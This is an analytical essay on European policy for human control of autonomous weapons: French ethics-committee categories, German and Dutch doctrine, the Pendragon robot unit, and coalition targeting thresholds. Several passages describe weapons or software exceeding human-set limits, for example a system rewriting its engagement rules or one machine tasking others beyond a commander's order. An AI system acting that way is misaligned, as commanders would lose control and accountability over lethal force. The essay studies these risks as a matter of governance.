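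Parly relied on three principles: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the permanence of command responsibility. The ministry's AI task force kept to them in its September 2019 report, *Artificial Intelligence in Support of Defence*. Permanent responsibility means that commanders answer for what a machine does even when it acts alone. For that to be reasonable, people must define and approve how the machine works, when the forces may use it and when it may open fire.

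Parly did not say how much control would be sufficient, but said France would never deploy a fully autonomous machine that made life-and-death decisions and escaped all human control. Parly also said that such weapons had no military value for a state that obeys the law, so they were easy to give up. Weapons with some autonomy were a harder question, which Parly put to a new Defence Ethics Committee in January 2020.

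### Who can change the rules

The committee had 18 members, among them retired generals, a neurologist, an aerospace engineer and the head of a banking group. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) is advice and binds nobody, but French officials have used its two categories ever since:

- A fully autonomous lethal weapon can change its own rules of operation, especially its rules for engaging targets, beyond the limits people have set. It can act without any assessment of the situation by a human commander.
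- A partly autonomous lethal weapon can identify, classify, intercept and engage targets, but only as a commander has directed after assessing the situation, and within limits of time and space. It must also have safeguards against failure, against misuse, and against commanders who stop assessing the situation or reporting on it.

Simple automatic devices, such as a sea mine that reacts to a passing warship, fall outside both categories.

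The categories differ in who can change the rules. A partly autonomous weapon may choose a target and kill within the commander's limits without anyone approving the shot. *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2021) quotes President Macron as saying in 2018 that a human must give the "green light". The committee's position fits that statement only if the "green light" means approving the launch rather than each attack.

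The committee rejected fully autonomous weapons, including their manufacture and export. It argued that such weapons would break the chain of command and violate a constitutional principle that France's political leaders must be free to direct the armed forces. It also argued that the weapons could not be relied on to comply with the law of armed conflict, and that they would be contrary to the honour, dignity and restraint France expects of its soldiers.

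The first two reasons are the most durable because they do not depend on how well the technology works. A weapon that sets its own mission takes a decision away from the people who are supposed to make it, even if it makes that decision well. The legal reason, however, could weaken if machines became better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians.

Jeangène Vilmer, who sat on the committee, raises the objection that France gives up nothing by rejecting fully autonomous weapons if it defines them as something nobody wants, and that rejecting them may make the weapons armies do want look acceptable. He replies that autonomy comes in degrees, and that focusing on real weapons is different from approving them.

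This reply is only partly convincing. The committee noted that some experts consider a machine that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms, since a person must have programmed it to do so. In 2020, two members of parliament had used a broader definition, covering weapons that choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. Read literally, that definition would include many loitering munitions. The French refusal therefore resembles Britain's promise of 2017, which also excluded almost no existing weapons. But most of the French committee's 25 guidelines are about weapons below the threshold, which the British ministry said little about in 2017.

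### The conditions applied to a loitering munition

Jeangène Vilmer counts Israel's Harop and Turkey's Kargu-2, both loitering munitions, as partly autonomous. The hypothetical munition that hunts for radars in the desert shows the main conditions most clearly.

| The committee's condition | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| The command sets the target, area, time, constraints and rules of engagement for each mission | One type of radar, inside the ten kilometres, for 40 minutes |
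| The weapon cannot leave these limits by itself | If it detects a missile launcher, it must not attack |
| Only the chain of command may change the targets or cancel the mission | The software cannot add the launcher to its list |
| In an emergency, the chain of command must be alerted and explicitly approve any new limits | This applies even if the launcher is about to fire |
| One weapon may not give another a mission outside the original limits | It may pass a radar's position to a second munition with the same orders, but may not send it after the launcher |
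| The forces must specify when a weapon may learn during a mission | The cautious choice is to fix the recognition software before launch |
| People must have the means to keep control, with emergency deactivation if necessary | An abort order by radio, or self-destruction if the link fails |
| The command must evaluate the consequences of lethal action | Somebody checks what the munition hit |

The committee also wanted legal reviews, testing throughout the weapon's life, training at every rank, and a formal record of who is responsible for what. It grouped its guarantees under five headings: command, risk control, compliance, competence and confidence.

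The rule about emergencies can delay a strike until it is too late. If the launcher will fire in three minutes and headquarters takes five to answer, the missile will leave while the munition is still circling overhead. The committee still lets commanders reduce this risk by delegating authority. For example, a captain near the front could have permission to approve one additional type of target, so a human would still make the decision.

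The conditions are less clear about a munition that nobody is monitoring. The committee suggested several safeguards, including self-destruction after a lost link. But under the French joint staff's definitions, which the committee reprinted, a "semi-autonomous" system that unexpectedly loses contact must keep to its last orders. Those orders could require it to return or allow it to keep searching for targets when nobody can stop it.

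Like the British ministry, the committee set no maximum area or duration. The six-hour mission over three towns, against any military vehicle, would still have a target, an area and a time limit. The French conditions are more precise than British policy about who may change a mission, but they do not specify how broad the original mission can be.

### How much a commander can foresee

The main weakness of the French position is that it assumes commanders know roughly what will happen within the limits they set. A weapon can obey every limit and still do something its commander never imagined, because the software identifies "one type of radar" by a pattern of numbers that may not match what the commander has in mind.

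Suppose that, in tests, the munition mistakes one civilian lorry in 500 for a radar vehicle. If five lorries cross the desert during the 40 minutes, the expected number of mistakes is 5 ÷ 500, or 0.01, a small risk that the first commander can knowingly accept. If 3,000 lorries pass through the three towns in six hours, the expected number is six. The second commander should therefore expect the munition to find a false target, and a single mistake is enough for it to attack a civilian lorry.

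So tight limits make a weapon's behaviour more foreseeable, which is a good argument for the committee's approach. But the one-in-500 figure applies only to the lorries in the tests. If the local water company's lorries carry a round tank that the engineers never photographed, the true rate could be much higher, and the commander would not know.

The committee saw this problem and warned that people may be unable to make sense of the patterns that machine learning finds, and that a weapon which learns during a mission may behave unexpectedly. It concluded that the line between the two categories must depend on the weapon's design, technical and organisational safeguards, and testing and certification, as well as on proper use. Learning should generally take place between missions, when engineers can check the result, and soldiers should have enough information to predict the weapon's objectives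 and take over when necessary. The committee also said that people must not be a last resort when the automation "doesn't know what to do", which is close to Hawley's complaint about Patriot.

This deals well with known error rates but less well with the water lorry. It relies on engineers and testers, rather than the commander, to foresee much of what could go wrong, and they can also miss things. The committee also softened its position by accepting that a weapon which overrides its specifications might in exceptional cases give an advantage that commanders would find acceptable.

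Under Article 30 of the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person is generally guilty of a crime only if they acted with intent and knowledge. Knowledge includes awareness that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who could not have foreseen the attack on the water lorry would probably not meet that test. French law can punish some kinds of serious negligence, which might cover a commander who ignored a known risk. But if nobody could have foreseen the strike, permanent responsibility might mean only that the commander must explain it to superiors and the public.

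### AMIAD and the Pendragon robots

Since 2024 the job of checking algorithms has belonged mainly to AMIAD, the armed forces ministry's agency for defence AI. Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026), in *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle*, a report for the French Senate, put its staff at 202 in March 2026, including 29 researchers, with more than 300 expected by 2027. It has a supercomputer that can train AI on secret data. (The computer is called ASGARD, like the British Army's targeting network, but the two are unrelated.)

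A unit of AMIAD called SANGRIA assesses the risks of algorithms meant for defence systems. It examines the whole system, including how people supervise it and take back control. This is the kind of technical safeguard the ethics committee wanted, although none of the unit's findings appears to be public. Good assessments also need good data, and AMIAD told the senators that it still collects much of its data by hand, with staff sometimes having to travel to fetch it.

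The committee had also asked France to keep national control over the technology in a weapon's critical functions, because a commander can hardly answer for software that nobody in the country can inspect. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, makes a similar point about putting French AI into French aircraft such as the Rafale. Thierry (2026) reports in *Un véritable changement de paradigme* that AMIAD works with the French company Mistral, and that the ministry uses Mistral's AI to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and run a robotic unit called Pendragon.

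Pendragon is the most important French trial of autonomy so far. AMIAD and the Army's Future Combat Command want about 20 drones and ground robots to operate as a combat unit by 2027. The machines are supposed to cooperate by themselves, using software that re-evaluates its tactics in real time, and to help a human commander decide and act. AMIAD expects the software to propose tactics that are not in current French doctrine.

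This will test the committee's conditions much harder than a single munition does. A commander might order the unit to watch a bridge. A drone then sees vehicles gathering at a ford two kilometres away, and the software sends three robots there. If the order covered crossings in general, the software has carried it out sensibly. If it covered only the bridge, one machine has given others a mission outside the original limits, and the chain of command should have approved it first. The wording of the order therefore matters a great deal when software can find moves that no officer has thought of.

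The doctrine for Pendragon was still being written in July 2026, and there was no settled plan for the unit after 2027. The senators thought the unit far too small, though 20 machines is a sensible number for testing whether orders like this one work.

### Pressure for more autonomy

The Defence Ethics Committee returned to the subject on 14 January 2025. Its *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025) covers AI in the French forces more widely and sets out nine principles and 12 guidelines. The first principle is that France will use armed force only in compliance with international law. According to Le Gleut and colleagues, the committee also thought that intense wars and mass attacks would probably require more automation, because people would otherwise react too slowly.

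The senators want to go further, recommending that France openly develop increasingly autonomous systems for defensive purposes without adding many new rules, and that it spend at least €1 billion on a robotic warfare programme modelled on Britain's ASGARD. They describe the French standard as "appropriate" human control, which they consider more practical than "meaningful" human control. In 2019 Parly had called for "sufficient" control. The Americans also use "appropriate" to describe human judgment, and the British use it to describe human involvement.

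The senators say that the human in charge of a partly autonomous weapon sets its limits in advance and then stays on the loop, able to interrupt it. Their example, a fire-and-forget missile, does not fit this description because, as they also say, nobody can redirect it after launch. The example also makes autonomy look more familiar than it is, because the crew firing such a missile has usually picked the target, whereas a loitering munition finds its own.

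They also argue that lethality loses its meaning when robots fight robots. That may be true of two drones over the sea, but a robot that attacks another robot in a village can still kill civilians nearby, so the committee's conditions should still apply to such fights.

### Responsibility before performance

The French case for human command starts from the fact that soldiers act under orders and someone is responsible for those orders. In the United States, Robert Work argued for teaming on the grounds that people and machines together would fight better than an opponent.

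If engineers built a weapon that made half as many mistaken strikes as a human crew but could revise its own mission, an army judging on performance alone should buy it. The French committee would reject it because nobody would have ordered the resulting attacks. Progress in AI therefore weakens the French argument less than it weakens one based on performance, since the French argument supports human authority even where the person does not improve the result.

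Each country uses both arguments but gives them different priority. The Pentagon's directive requires human judgment, and Scharre's centaur concept leaves moral responsibility with the person. The French committee listed speed, precision and the protection of soldiers among the benefits of partly autonomous weapons, but made human command the condition for having them.

The French and American approaches often allow the same weapons. Jeangène Vilmer compares France's partly autonomous category with the American "semi-autonomous" one, but the American category is narrower. A munition that finds and attacks a radar on its own is autonomous under the American definition and partly autonomous under the French one, and either government could approve it.

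Starting from responsibility also has a weakness, because an army can assign responsibility without giving anyone real control, as with the captain who had 200 targets to review before dawn. The committee's formal record of everyone's duties would be a better safeguard if the people named in it had to state before each mission what they expected the weapon to do. Investigators could then compare those expectations with what happened.

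## Germany and the Netherlands: human control as a condition of teaming

Germany and the Netherlands considered what people must control before they paid much attention to how soldiers and machines should work together. Officials in both countries accept that weapons will choose and fire at some targets by themselves, and have tried to work out what people must do beforehand to make that acceptable. The Dutch government had official advice on this by 2015, three years before the British concept note. The German defence ministry set out its requirements in detail only in April 2026.

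### A drone company and a principle

By then, the German army had been thinking about fast, heavily automated combat for years. *KI in den LaSK* (2019), a position paper on AI in land forces from the army's development office (Amt für Heeresentwicklung), opens with an imagined battle. Lieutenant Colonel Fuchs's battalion is defending an electricity substation with help from a company that has four platoons of 5,000 drones each. Fuchs orders some of the drones to form a barrier. When enemy vehicles drive into it, several hundred drones rise within seconds, destroy the vehicles' sensors and mark the vehicles for other weapons.

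Nobody could assign that many drones to targets one at a time. The office expected what NATO circles were calling "hyperwar", in which decisions that used to take hours would take minutes or seconds. In the most intense phases, commanders would still release weapons, but for a particular area and period instead of individual targets. Fuchs decides to set up a barrier, and software assigns each drone a vehicle to attack.

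The same paper states that people must keep the power to decide over life and death. The two positions are compatible only if releasing weapons for use in a given area and period counts as such a decision. That is easy to accept for a field that only tanks will cross, but much harder for a road that refugees are also using.

The paper defines a lethal autonomous weapon very narrowly. The weapon must be intended primarily to use lethal force solely against people, and must assess its situation, decide, act and learn without any human influence. The definition excludes weapons meant mainly for use against objects such as tanks or aircraft, and any weapon that an operator can override or call off at any time. The army said it also had military reasons for not wanting lethal autonomous weapons. But under this definition, it could have bought a missile that sought out tanks and that nobody could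 stop, without contradicting that statement. Britain's 2017 definition had the same defect.

The office was more practical about teaming. It wanted AI to improve the whole force, particularly when working with people, and it wanted studies and trials to establish this before the army bought anything, because AI's effectiveness often cannot be predicted. This is a better test than the one in the British note. The office also expected AI to replace some people entirely, since having a person at every step would keep the process too slow.

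A change in terminology is a small sign of British influence. In 2019 the office announced a follow-up paper on "Robotics and Autonomous Systems". Amt für Heeresentwicklung's *Entwicklung und Einsatz Automatisierter Systeme* (2020), a set of slides, calls the draft "Remote and Automated Systems", the British note's term. The change may be a coincidence, but it fits the army's eagerness to avoid the word "autonomous".

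### From a coalition promise to a ministry rule

In their 2021 coalition agreement, Germany's Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats rejected lethal autonomous weapons "completely" beyond human control and promised to work for an international ban on them. This position covered almost no real weapons, because nearly all are under some human control, and the parties did not say what control those weapons would need. The agreement also allowed the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, to arm its drones, after years of political argument.

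Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, complained that Germany had no official document on autonomy in weapons, although several of its partners did. He thought this weakened Germany's influence at the United Nations and made it harder to develop and certify weapons with allies. It also left the government with little to tell campaigners, whose worries he considered partly justified.

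BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the German defence ministry's concept for AI, came into force on 9 April 2026. The public version is largely based on a classified one. Its most important statement on weapons is that human control is not the same as human interaction. The concept says people should take part in selecting and engaging targets whenever possible, but that not every use of a weapon requires this. Their involvement depends on the situation, and may be lower in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

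For weapons with autonomous functions, the ministry instead lists what people must do. Among other things, they must understand how the weapon works and how its surroundings affect it, be able to monitor its reliability, and set a precise framework for each mission, including its goal, types of target, duration and area. They must also take responsibility for using it, and may use it only within a responsible chain of command. Germany developed this position with France, which may explain why the list resembles the French ethics committee's conditions for partly autonomous weapons.

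The list would probably allow the loitering munition that searches ten kilometres of desert for one type of radar to attack with nobody watching. Over three towns, the same munition would still have a goal, a time limit and an area, but the ministry's remark about cities suggests that a person should then take part in the attack. The ministry has given more guidance than Britain has published, but like Britain it gave no maximum area or duration.

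The ministry added duties that apply to AI more widely. Specialists who did not help to develop a system must validate it. A high-risk system must pass "zero-failure tests", presumably on cases it must never get wrong, such as a clearly marked ambulance. Staff must be able to spot a faulty proposal from the software, and in critical areas they must keep practising without AI.

The ministry describes AI as a tool that supports decisions and not an autonomous decision-maker, which is hard to reconcile with a weapon that attacks without human interaction. It also wants to keep reviewing its ethical principles and adapt them if necessary, partly so that Germany can face an opponent that does not share its values. In a war, such a review seems more likely to loosen the rules than to tighten them.

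### Turning ethics into a checklist for engineers

The Future Combat Air System was a plan by France, Germany and Spain for a crewed fighter that would fly with drones called remote carriers, all linked by a "combat cloud". While the ministry lacked a policy, Airbus and the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE started a panel of engineers and outside experts in Germany in 2019 to propose requirements that would set ethical and legal limits on the project.

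FCAS Forum's *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System* lists a writer, a theologian, a Foreign Office official and Sauer among the panel's members. It also lists three people from Airbus, so the panel was less independent of the manufacturer than its founders suggested, but engineers were more likely to use advice they had helped to write.

According to FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), an Airbus white paper assessed eight military uses of AI against a European Union expert group's list of questions for trustworthy AI. Such a checklist can show that operators need to understand a system's output, but it does not specify what engineers should put on the screen.

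The next step was a demonstrator that would let air force officers experience the problem. Koch (2022), in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, describes one built around a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The operator controls the sensors on a remote carrier flying ahead of the crewed jet, and has to identify vehicles that the software proposes as targets. Here is how the check might go, following Koch's design but with invented details:

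1. The software combines video with intercepted radio signals and highlights a lorry beside a wood. The label reads "air defence radar, 91 percent".
2. The operator asks for an enlarged image. Shading shows which part of the lorry the software relied on most, a tall mast on the roof.
3. The operator asks which sensor tipped the balance. The camera alone gave only 55 percent, and the radio signals did the rest.
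4. The operator asks for a check against the rules of engagement, which set out when forces may attack. The lorry is a permitted type of target and is outside the no-strike zone.
5. The operator realises that a television van also has a mast, and that the signals could be coming from something hidden in the wood. The operator sends the remote carrier round for another look instead of confirming the target.

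Without steps 2 and 3, the operator would have seen only a high number and a box around a lorry. The dialogue gives the operator a reason to doubt the number, which is much more useful than a button for rejecting it. Koch calls the aim "meaningful authorization".

The confirmation dialogues are optional, so a busy operator can skip them. They also take time. If each check takes 20 seconds and the software proposes 12 vehicles, the operator needs four minutes, during which the air defences may fire or move. Koch recognises that the time available for people keeps shrinking, and accepts that fully automated weapons on uncrewed aircraft may sometimes be justified, provided that a particular person is always responsible.

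Koch thinks engineers could build simple rules into the software, such as a no-fly zone or a probability below which the system may not attack automatically. But proportionality, the legal rule against excessive civilian harm, requires a value judgement that Koch does not think an algorithm can make. In the example, the software can measure the distance from the lorry to a farmhouse but cannot decide whether destroying a radar justifies the danger to the family inside.

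Even the minimum probability involves a moral choice. If the software's probabilities are accurate, then

expected mistaken attacks ≤ number of attacks × (1 − minimum probability)

With a minimum of 98 percent, up to two in 100 attacks could be mistakes on average. Koch also notes that such a setting might imply that attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable. Somebody has to choose the number, and it would be better for a minister to choose it openly than for a programmer to set it by default.

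Koch proposed having operators do the task both with and without AI, but the paper gives only the design and no results. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*, Airbus later commissioned an explainable-AI demonstrator, involving former fighter pilots, to prepare for certification. But *Ethics by Design für FCAS* (Grohs and Koch, 2023) still listed where meaningful human control is possible as a question for the demonstrator. After four years, the panel had a good method for examining a proposed target but no settled rule about when an operator must use it.

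### An aircraft programme without an aircraft

On 8 June 2026 the German government said that France and Germany had agreed to abandon their joint fighter because Dassault and Airbus could not work together (AFP, *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*). A German official said that the core of the programme, the network that connects aircraft and drones, would continue as a European system. Euronews (2026) expected separate national aircraft within a common technological framework.

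Germany has not chosen a replacement. Defence minister Boris Pistorius expects a decision in principle by the end of March 2027 (aero.de, *Pistorius*, 2026). *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (Linnemann, 2026) reported in mid-November that the choice of partner was still open.

The panel's work could survive this, because the target check depends on the network and the remote carriers, not on the fighter. However, if Germany joins a programme that other countries have already designed, its engineers will have less say over what the operator sees. Industry insiders have mentioned the British-Italian-Japanese fighter as one option.

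### Buying strike drones

The Bundeswehr has meanwhile moved ahead with simpler weapons, testing loitering munitions from the German companies Helsing and Stark in 2025. The Bundestag's budget committee approved the first orders in February 2026. Stenglin pointed out in *KI im Militär* that the Bundeswehr had decided to buy such weapons while it still lacked a strategy for AI. The ministry's concept came into force about six weeks after the committee's approval.

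The Bundesregierung's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), a reply to questions from the opposition party AfD, explains how the government reconciles the purchase with its promises. The government distinguishes between weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It rejects only the last and wants them banned. It considers AI-supported weapons necessary for defence, and counts loitering munitions among the technologies that make NATO's deterrence credible.

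The purchase therefore doesn't break the 2021 promise, which in any case bound only an earlier government. The ministry's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, which the 2026 concept kept almost unchanged, also doesn't cover a munition built to destroy vehicles.

Whether the munitions satisfy the new list of human duties depends partly on when they lose their data link. When Helsing introduced its HX-2 in 2024, it said that the drone could search for and engage targets without a data link, and that a human would stay in or on the loop for all critical decisions. Both can be true if the operator approves the target before the link fails. But if the drone loses contact before it finds a target, the only human control left is the limits the operator set before launch. The German concept allows this in some settings, so crews need to know which ones.

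Asked who is responsible under international law if a software fault leads to an attack on civilians, the government replied that this could only be assessed case by case. That may be legally correct, but the concept requires people to take responsibility for violations committed with such weapons, and the ministry could at least have said which people it meant.

### The Dutch "wider loop"

The Dutch government asked for advice on autonomous weapons before there were any to buy. In October 2015 two official bodies, the Advisory Council on International Affairs and a committee of international lawyers, published a joint report. They defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets matching preset criteria, after a person has decided to use it, and that nobody can stop once the attack has begun. The desert munition fits this definition well. Unlike the German and British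 definitions of the time, the Dutch one described a weapon that engineers could build.

The advisers concluded that such weapons must remain under meaningful human control, but they placed that control in what they called the wider loop, where people decide what to attack, choose a weapon, set the criteria for targets and estimate the harm to civilians. If people do this carefully, the weapon can be under meaningful human control even though no one can call it back. The advisers saw no need for a ban, because they thought machines that set their own goals were at least decades away. The government accepted this approach.

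The wider loop fits how armed forces already work, since officers often spend hours planning a strike that takes seconds. Its weakness is that plans go out of date. If friendly troops capture the radar after launch, careful planning will not protect them from the strike. The wider loop also relies on officers taking responsibility for results they see only later, the situation in which people in van der Waa's simulation felt least responsible.

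The two bodies returned to the subject in December 2021, after AI had improved quickly. They recommended banning fully autonomous weapons and regulating partly autonomous ones. They also recommended investing in the technology, because they believed a country needs to understand such weapons to regulate or defend against them. In 2022 the Netherlands, Germany, France and four other European states proposed a similar division at the United Nations, with a ban on weapons completely outside human control and rules for the rest.

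The defence ministry's data science and AI strategy for 2023 to 2027 mainly addresses the investment half of this advice, setting out how the forces will get the data, skills and technology they need to use AI. It adds little to what the advisers had said about weapons, and it draws on NATO's principles for responsible use.

### Armed robots in Lithuania

The Dutch army was among the first in NATO to put armed ground robots into an operational unit. In September 2022, the 13th Light Brigade's experimental unit for robotics and autonomous systems took four THeMIS vehicles to Lithuania, where Dutch troops were serving in a NATO battlegroup. THeMIS is a tracked robot, about the size of a small car, made by the Estonian company Milrem. The Dutch vehicles carried machine guns.

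Soldiers operated the guns by remote control, so a person made every decision to fire. This was much stricter than Dutch policy required. It was also the sensible way to begin, because troops could learn where a robot is useful in a fight without relying on it to make decisions.

Lieutenant Colonel Sjoerd Mevissen, the unit's commander, told Janes that the robots were with an operational unit close to Russian forces, not simply being tested on a training ground. Soldiers who have to keep a robot running beside their own vehicles for weeks will find faults that don't show up in a demonstration. But Mevissen's remarks describe the conditions of the trial and are not evidence that a platoon with the robots fought better than one without them.

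The trial also did not test the hardest part of Dutch policy, the wider loop, which is meant for weapons that work without an operator's full attention or a working radio link. A remotely controlled gun needs both. To test the wider loop, testers would have to ask officers to set a robot's limits in advance, then cut the link and compare what the robot did with what the officers had expected.

### What a person has to do, and when

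Both countries put most of the human work before the attack:

| Stage | Germany, under the 2026 concept | The Netherlands, under the official advice |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Train the users, test the weapon and review its legality. Set the goal, target types, area and duration of the mission | Choose the target or target criteria and the weapon, estimate civilian harm, and decide to launch |
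| During the attack | Take part in selecting and engaging targets whenever possible, especially near civilians | No general duty to approve each target or be able to stop the weapon |
| Afterwards | Answer for the decision and for any breach of the law | Answer for the decision |

The main difference, shown in the middle row, is that the German ministry requires a reason for an attack without human interaction, whereas the Dutch advisers accepted one if the planning was good enough. The German version is safer because it makes officers ask whether somebody could have watched, but "whenever possible" may not mean much in a war with constant jamming.

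### Whether control costs speed

Critics argue that such requirements will slow German and Dutch forces against an opponent that ignores them. The AfD members saw a paradox in demanding both human control and the speed of an algorithm. In *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz*, a paper for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues (2026) warn of considerable gaps in Germany's abilities on the digital battlefield and want the Bundeswehr to use much more AI, though their main argument does not attack human control. The defence ministry itself expects to face opponents who hand more and more decisions to machines.

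Asked whether the need for human control could make defences against drone swarms less effective, the German government replied publicly that there was no such danger, because the Bundeswehr always follows the law and its rules of engagement. This answer is poor because following the law does not make human operators any faster.

German policy already relaxes the requirement for human control where speed matters most. A ship's crew facing a swarm far from civilians may let its guns fire without approving each shot. The requirement causes delay mainly in attacks on land, where the extra time can let people catch the AI's errors. According to Koch, AI may detect objects that do not exist, miss ones that do, or work from false data planted by an enemy. An enemy who knows that nobody checks the targets has a strong reason to plant such data.

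Suppose the software proposes 40 missile launchers, of which 30 are decoys. A force that attacks all of them at once uses 40 munitions to destroy ten launchers. If an operator spends 15 seconds checking each one and recognises 20 of the decoys, the force saves half its munitions, but the checks take ten minutes. If the real launchers drive away after five minutes, about half will escape before the operator checks them.

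Human control can therefore make a force more effective as well as more lawful when mistakes are likely or serious and the target will still be there in ten minutes. When targets are fleeting and easy to recognise, it makes the force much less effective. The legal reason for control applies in both cases, because commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If some of the 40 objects were farm lorries and not decoys, the checks would save lives.

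## Allied forces fighting together under different rules on human control

Each of these rules binds only the forces of the country that wrote it, but NATO's members expect to fight together over shared networks. A single strike could involve a sensor, a network and a weapon from three countries that disagree about what a person must do before it happens. Existing coalition practice is a better way to handle such disagreements than letting the strictest country decide for everyone, but only if the allies settle the details before a battle.

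### One launcher, three allies

Suppose allied troops are holding a river line. Ally A's drone films a lorry beside a barn on the far bank. Software on Ally B's network combines the video with a radio intercept, labels the lorry a rocket launcher and assigns it to the nearest weapon, a loitering munition that Ally C launched 20 minutes ago. The launcher will be ready to fire in 90 seconds and the munition needs 40 seconds to reach it, which leaves 50 seconds for a decision.

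Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, describes a coalition with three rules, which can be given to these allies. Ally A requires a person to approve each strike. Ally B allows strikes without individual approval inside an area that a commander has approved in advance. Ally C treats the strike as routine self-defence, which needs no specific authorisation. The answers depend on where the launcher is and what it is doing:

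| Situation | A: a person approves each strike | B: strikes allowed in an approved area | C: self-defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to fire, inside the area | Only if an officer approves within 50 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| About to fire, 300 metres outside the area | Only if an officer approves within 50 seconds | Only if a commander extends the area | Yes |
| Driving away after firing, inside the area | Only if an officer approves before it disappears | Yes | No, because it is no longer an immediate threat |

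No ally is the strictest in every case. Ally B has the strictest rule when the launcher is just outside the area, but the most permissive one when the launcher is inside the area and driving away. To "follow the strictest ally", the software would therefore have to check every ally's rule against every target, rather than apply one country's rules throughout.

It is also unclear whether A's rule applies, since A supplied only the video. The British standard, for example, covers weapons that identify, select and attack targets, so on that wording it does not cover a drone that only films. A British drone could therefore help an ally carry out a strike that Britain would not allow its own munitions to carry out.

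### Who answers for a mistake

Nobody has decided in advance who would be responsible if the munition struck and the lorry turned out to be a rig for drilling water wells. Oktenli identifies three candidates: the state whose weapon struck, the state whose sensors and data led to the strike, and the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold for attacking.

Each has a plausible defence. C's officers can point out that their munition hit the target the network assigned. B's commander can reply that the software's confidence score had reached the agreed level and that C had agreed to take targets from it. A's officers only shared a video, and would have wanted a closer look before anyone fired.

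International law gives A some protection. A state that helps another commit an unlawful act is generally responsible only if it knew the circumstances, and A might not have heard of the strike until it was over. If the strike was an honest mistake, it may not have been unlawful.

The three allies made different decisions, and each should answer for its own. A should answer for the quality and age of its video, B for the confidence level it set, and C for letting its weapon accept targets without a check of its own. The allies would have to agree on this before the operation, since after a bad strike each government would have a strong reason to blame the other two.

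### Common machines, national authority

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, argues that NATO has standardised its machines but not the authority under which they act. Allies treat interoperability as the ability of their systems to exchange data and work as one. NATO's six principles require AI to be accountable and governable but don't determine whose threshold applies when two allies' systems act together in the same second.

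Oktenli worries that a strike by automated forces that meets one ally's permissive threshold could commit the whole coalition to consequences that its cautious members never authorised and would discover only afterwards. The more common worry is that automated forces will start a war because one rival misreads another. Oktenli accepts that the problem between allies is not yet a crisis.

Under the proposed remedy, each state would declare its threshold in machine-readable form before a coalition fields a shared autonomous system. The system would apply the strictest declared threshold by default and log which one it applied at the moment of action. Allies would also rehearse disagreements about thresholds in their exercises.

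Oktenli made a related case a month earlier in Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), using the navies of AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. In February 2026, more than 200 of their personnel tested about 30 autonomous capabilities on Australia's east coast. The three navies had shown in earlier exercises in the series that they could control one another's autonomous systems, so the example of the launcher is plausible.

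In that article, Oktenli also proposes that allies publish their rules on when a machine may attack, when it must ask a person and how they can recall it. But Oktenli warns that an enemy could exploit visible differences between their rules by staging provocations that only some allies' machines would answer. If allies published detailed rules, an enemy would not need to probe for these differences. It would be safer for allies to exchange the details in confidence and publish only the general standard.

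Oktenli is also too generous in thinking that NATO has largely succeeded in making its machines work together. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the London think tank RUSI, describes the seamless connection of any sensor, decision-maker and weapon as more a vision than an operational reality. This makes Oktenli's remedy more practical, because it is much easier to agree on rules while engineers are still building the network.

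Oktenli also argues that a coalition commander cannot resolve the conflict, because machines act faster than the commander can decide. That is true of the 50 seconds before the strike, but somebody had already approved B's area and set the network's confidence level, and Oktenli counts the commander among the people who might be responsible. The commander's decision now comes earlier, as it does in the Dutch "wider loop". The allies need to settle whose agreement the commander must have before switching the network on.

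### How coalitions already handle national limits

Allies have long disagreed about targets. Tollast and colleagues recall that during the Kosovo crisis, the allies argued at length over whether to strike Serbian infrastructure or concentrate on Serbian forces.

Coalitions have ways to handle national limits on the use of force. In Britain, a targeting directive defines who or what the forces may target and who can take which decisions. Rules of engagement set the circumstances in which they may use force, and separate lists identify restricted targets and places they must not strike. Commanders can delegate many decisions, but ministers and senior officials keep some of the most sensitive ones.

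In coalition air campaigns, national representatives at the headquarters have also been able to stop their country's aircraft from carrying out a strike that national law or policy forbids. Officers call this playing a "red card". The coalition can then offer the target to another member.

If allies combine their no-strike lists, one country's objection protects a hospital from all of them, whereas a red card withdraws only the objecting country's forces. Oktenli's default resembles the combined list, since the most cautious ally's threshold would apply to the whole system.

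The red card, under which each ally would control only its own contribution, is the better model for a shared kill chain. A could declare in advance that its allies may use its video only for strikes that a person has approved. For any other strike, the network would look for another sensor. If B had its own drone nearby, B and C could attack the launcher under their own rules without A's help. If only A could see the launcher, the strike would have to wait for an officer to approve it.

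Software would have to do this, because a national representative could not study the launcher and raise an objection within 50 seconds. Oktenli is therefore right that states should declare their thresholds beforehand. The arrangement would still cause resentment if A withheld video that could have saved B's soldiers. It would also be hard to enforce once B's staff had seen the video and knew where to look.

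An ally that withdraws from a strike should still pass on its reasons. Tollast and colleagues warn that one force may identify a risk to civilians while an ally's unconnected system marks the same target as legitimate. If A's analysts think the lorry might be a drilling rig, they should tell B and C, whatever A's policy on approval.

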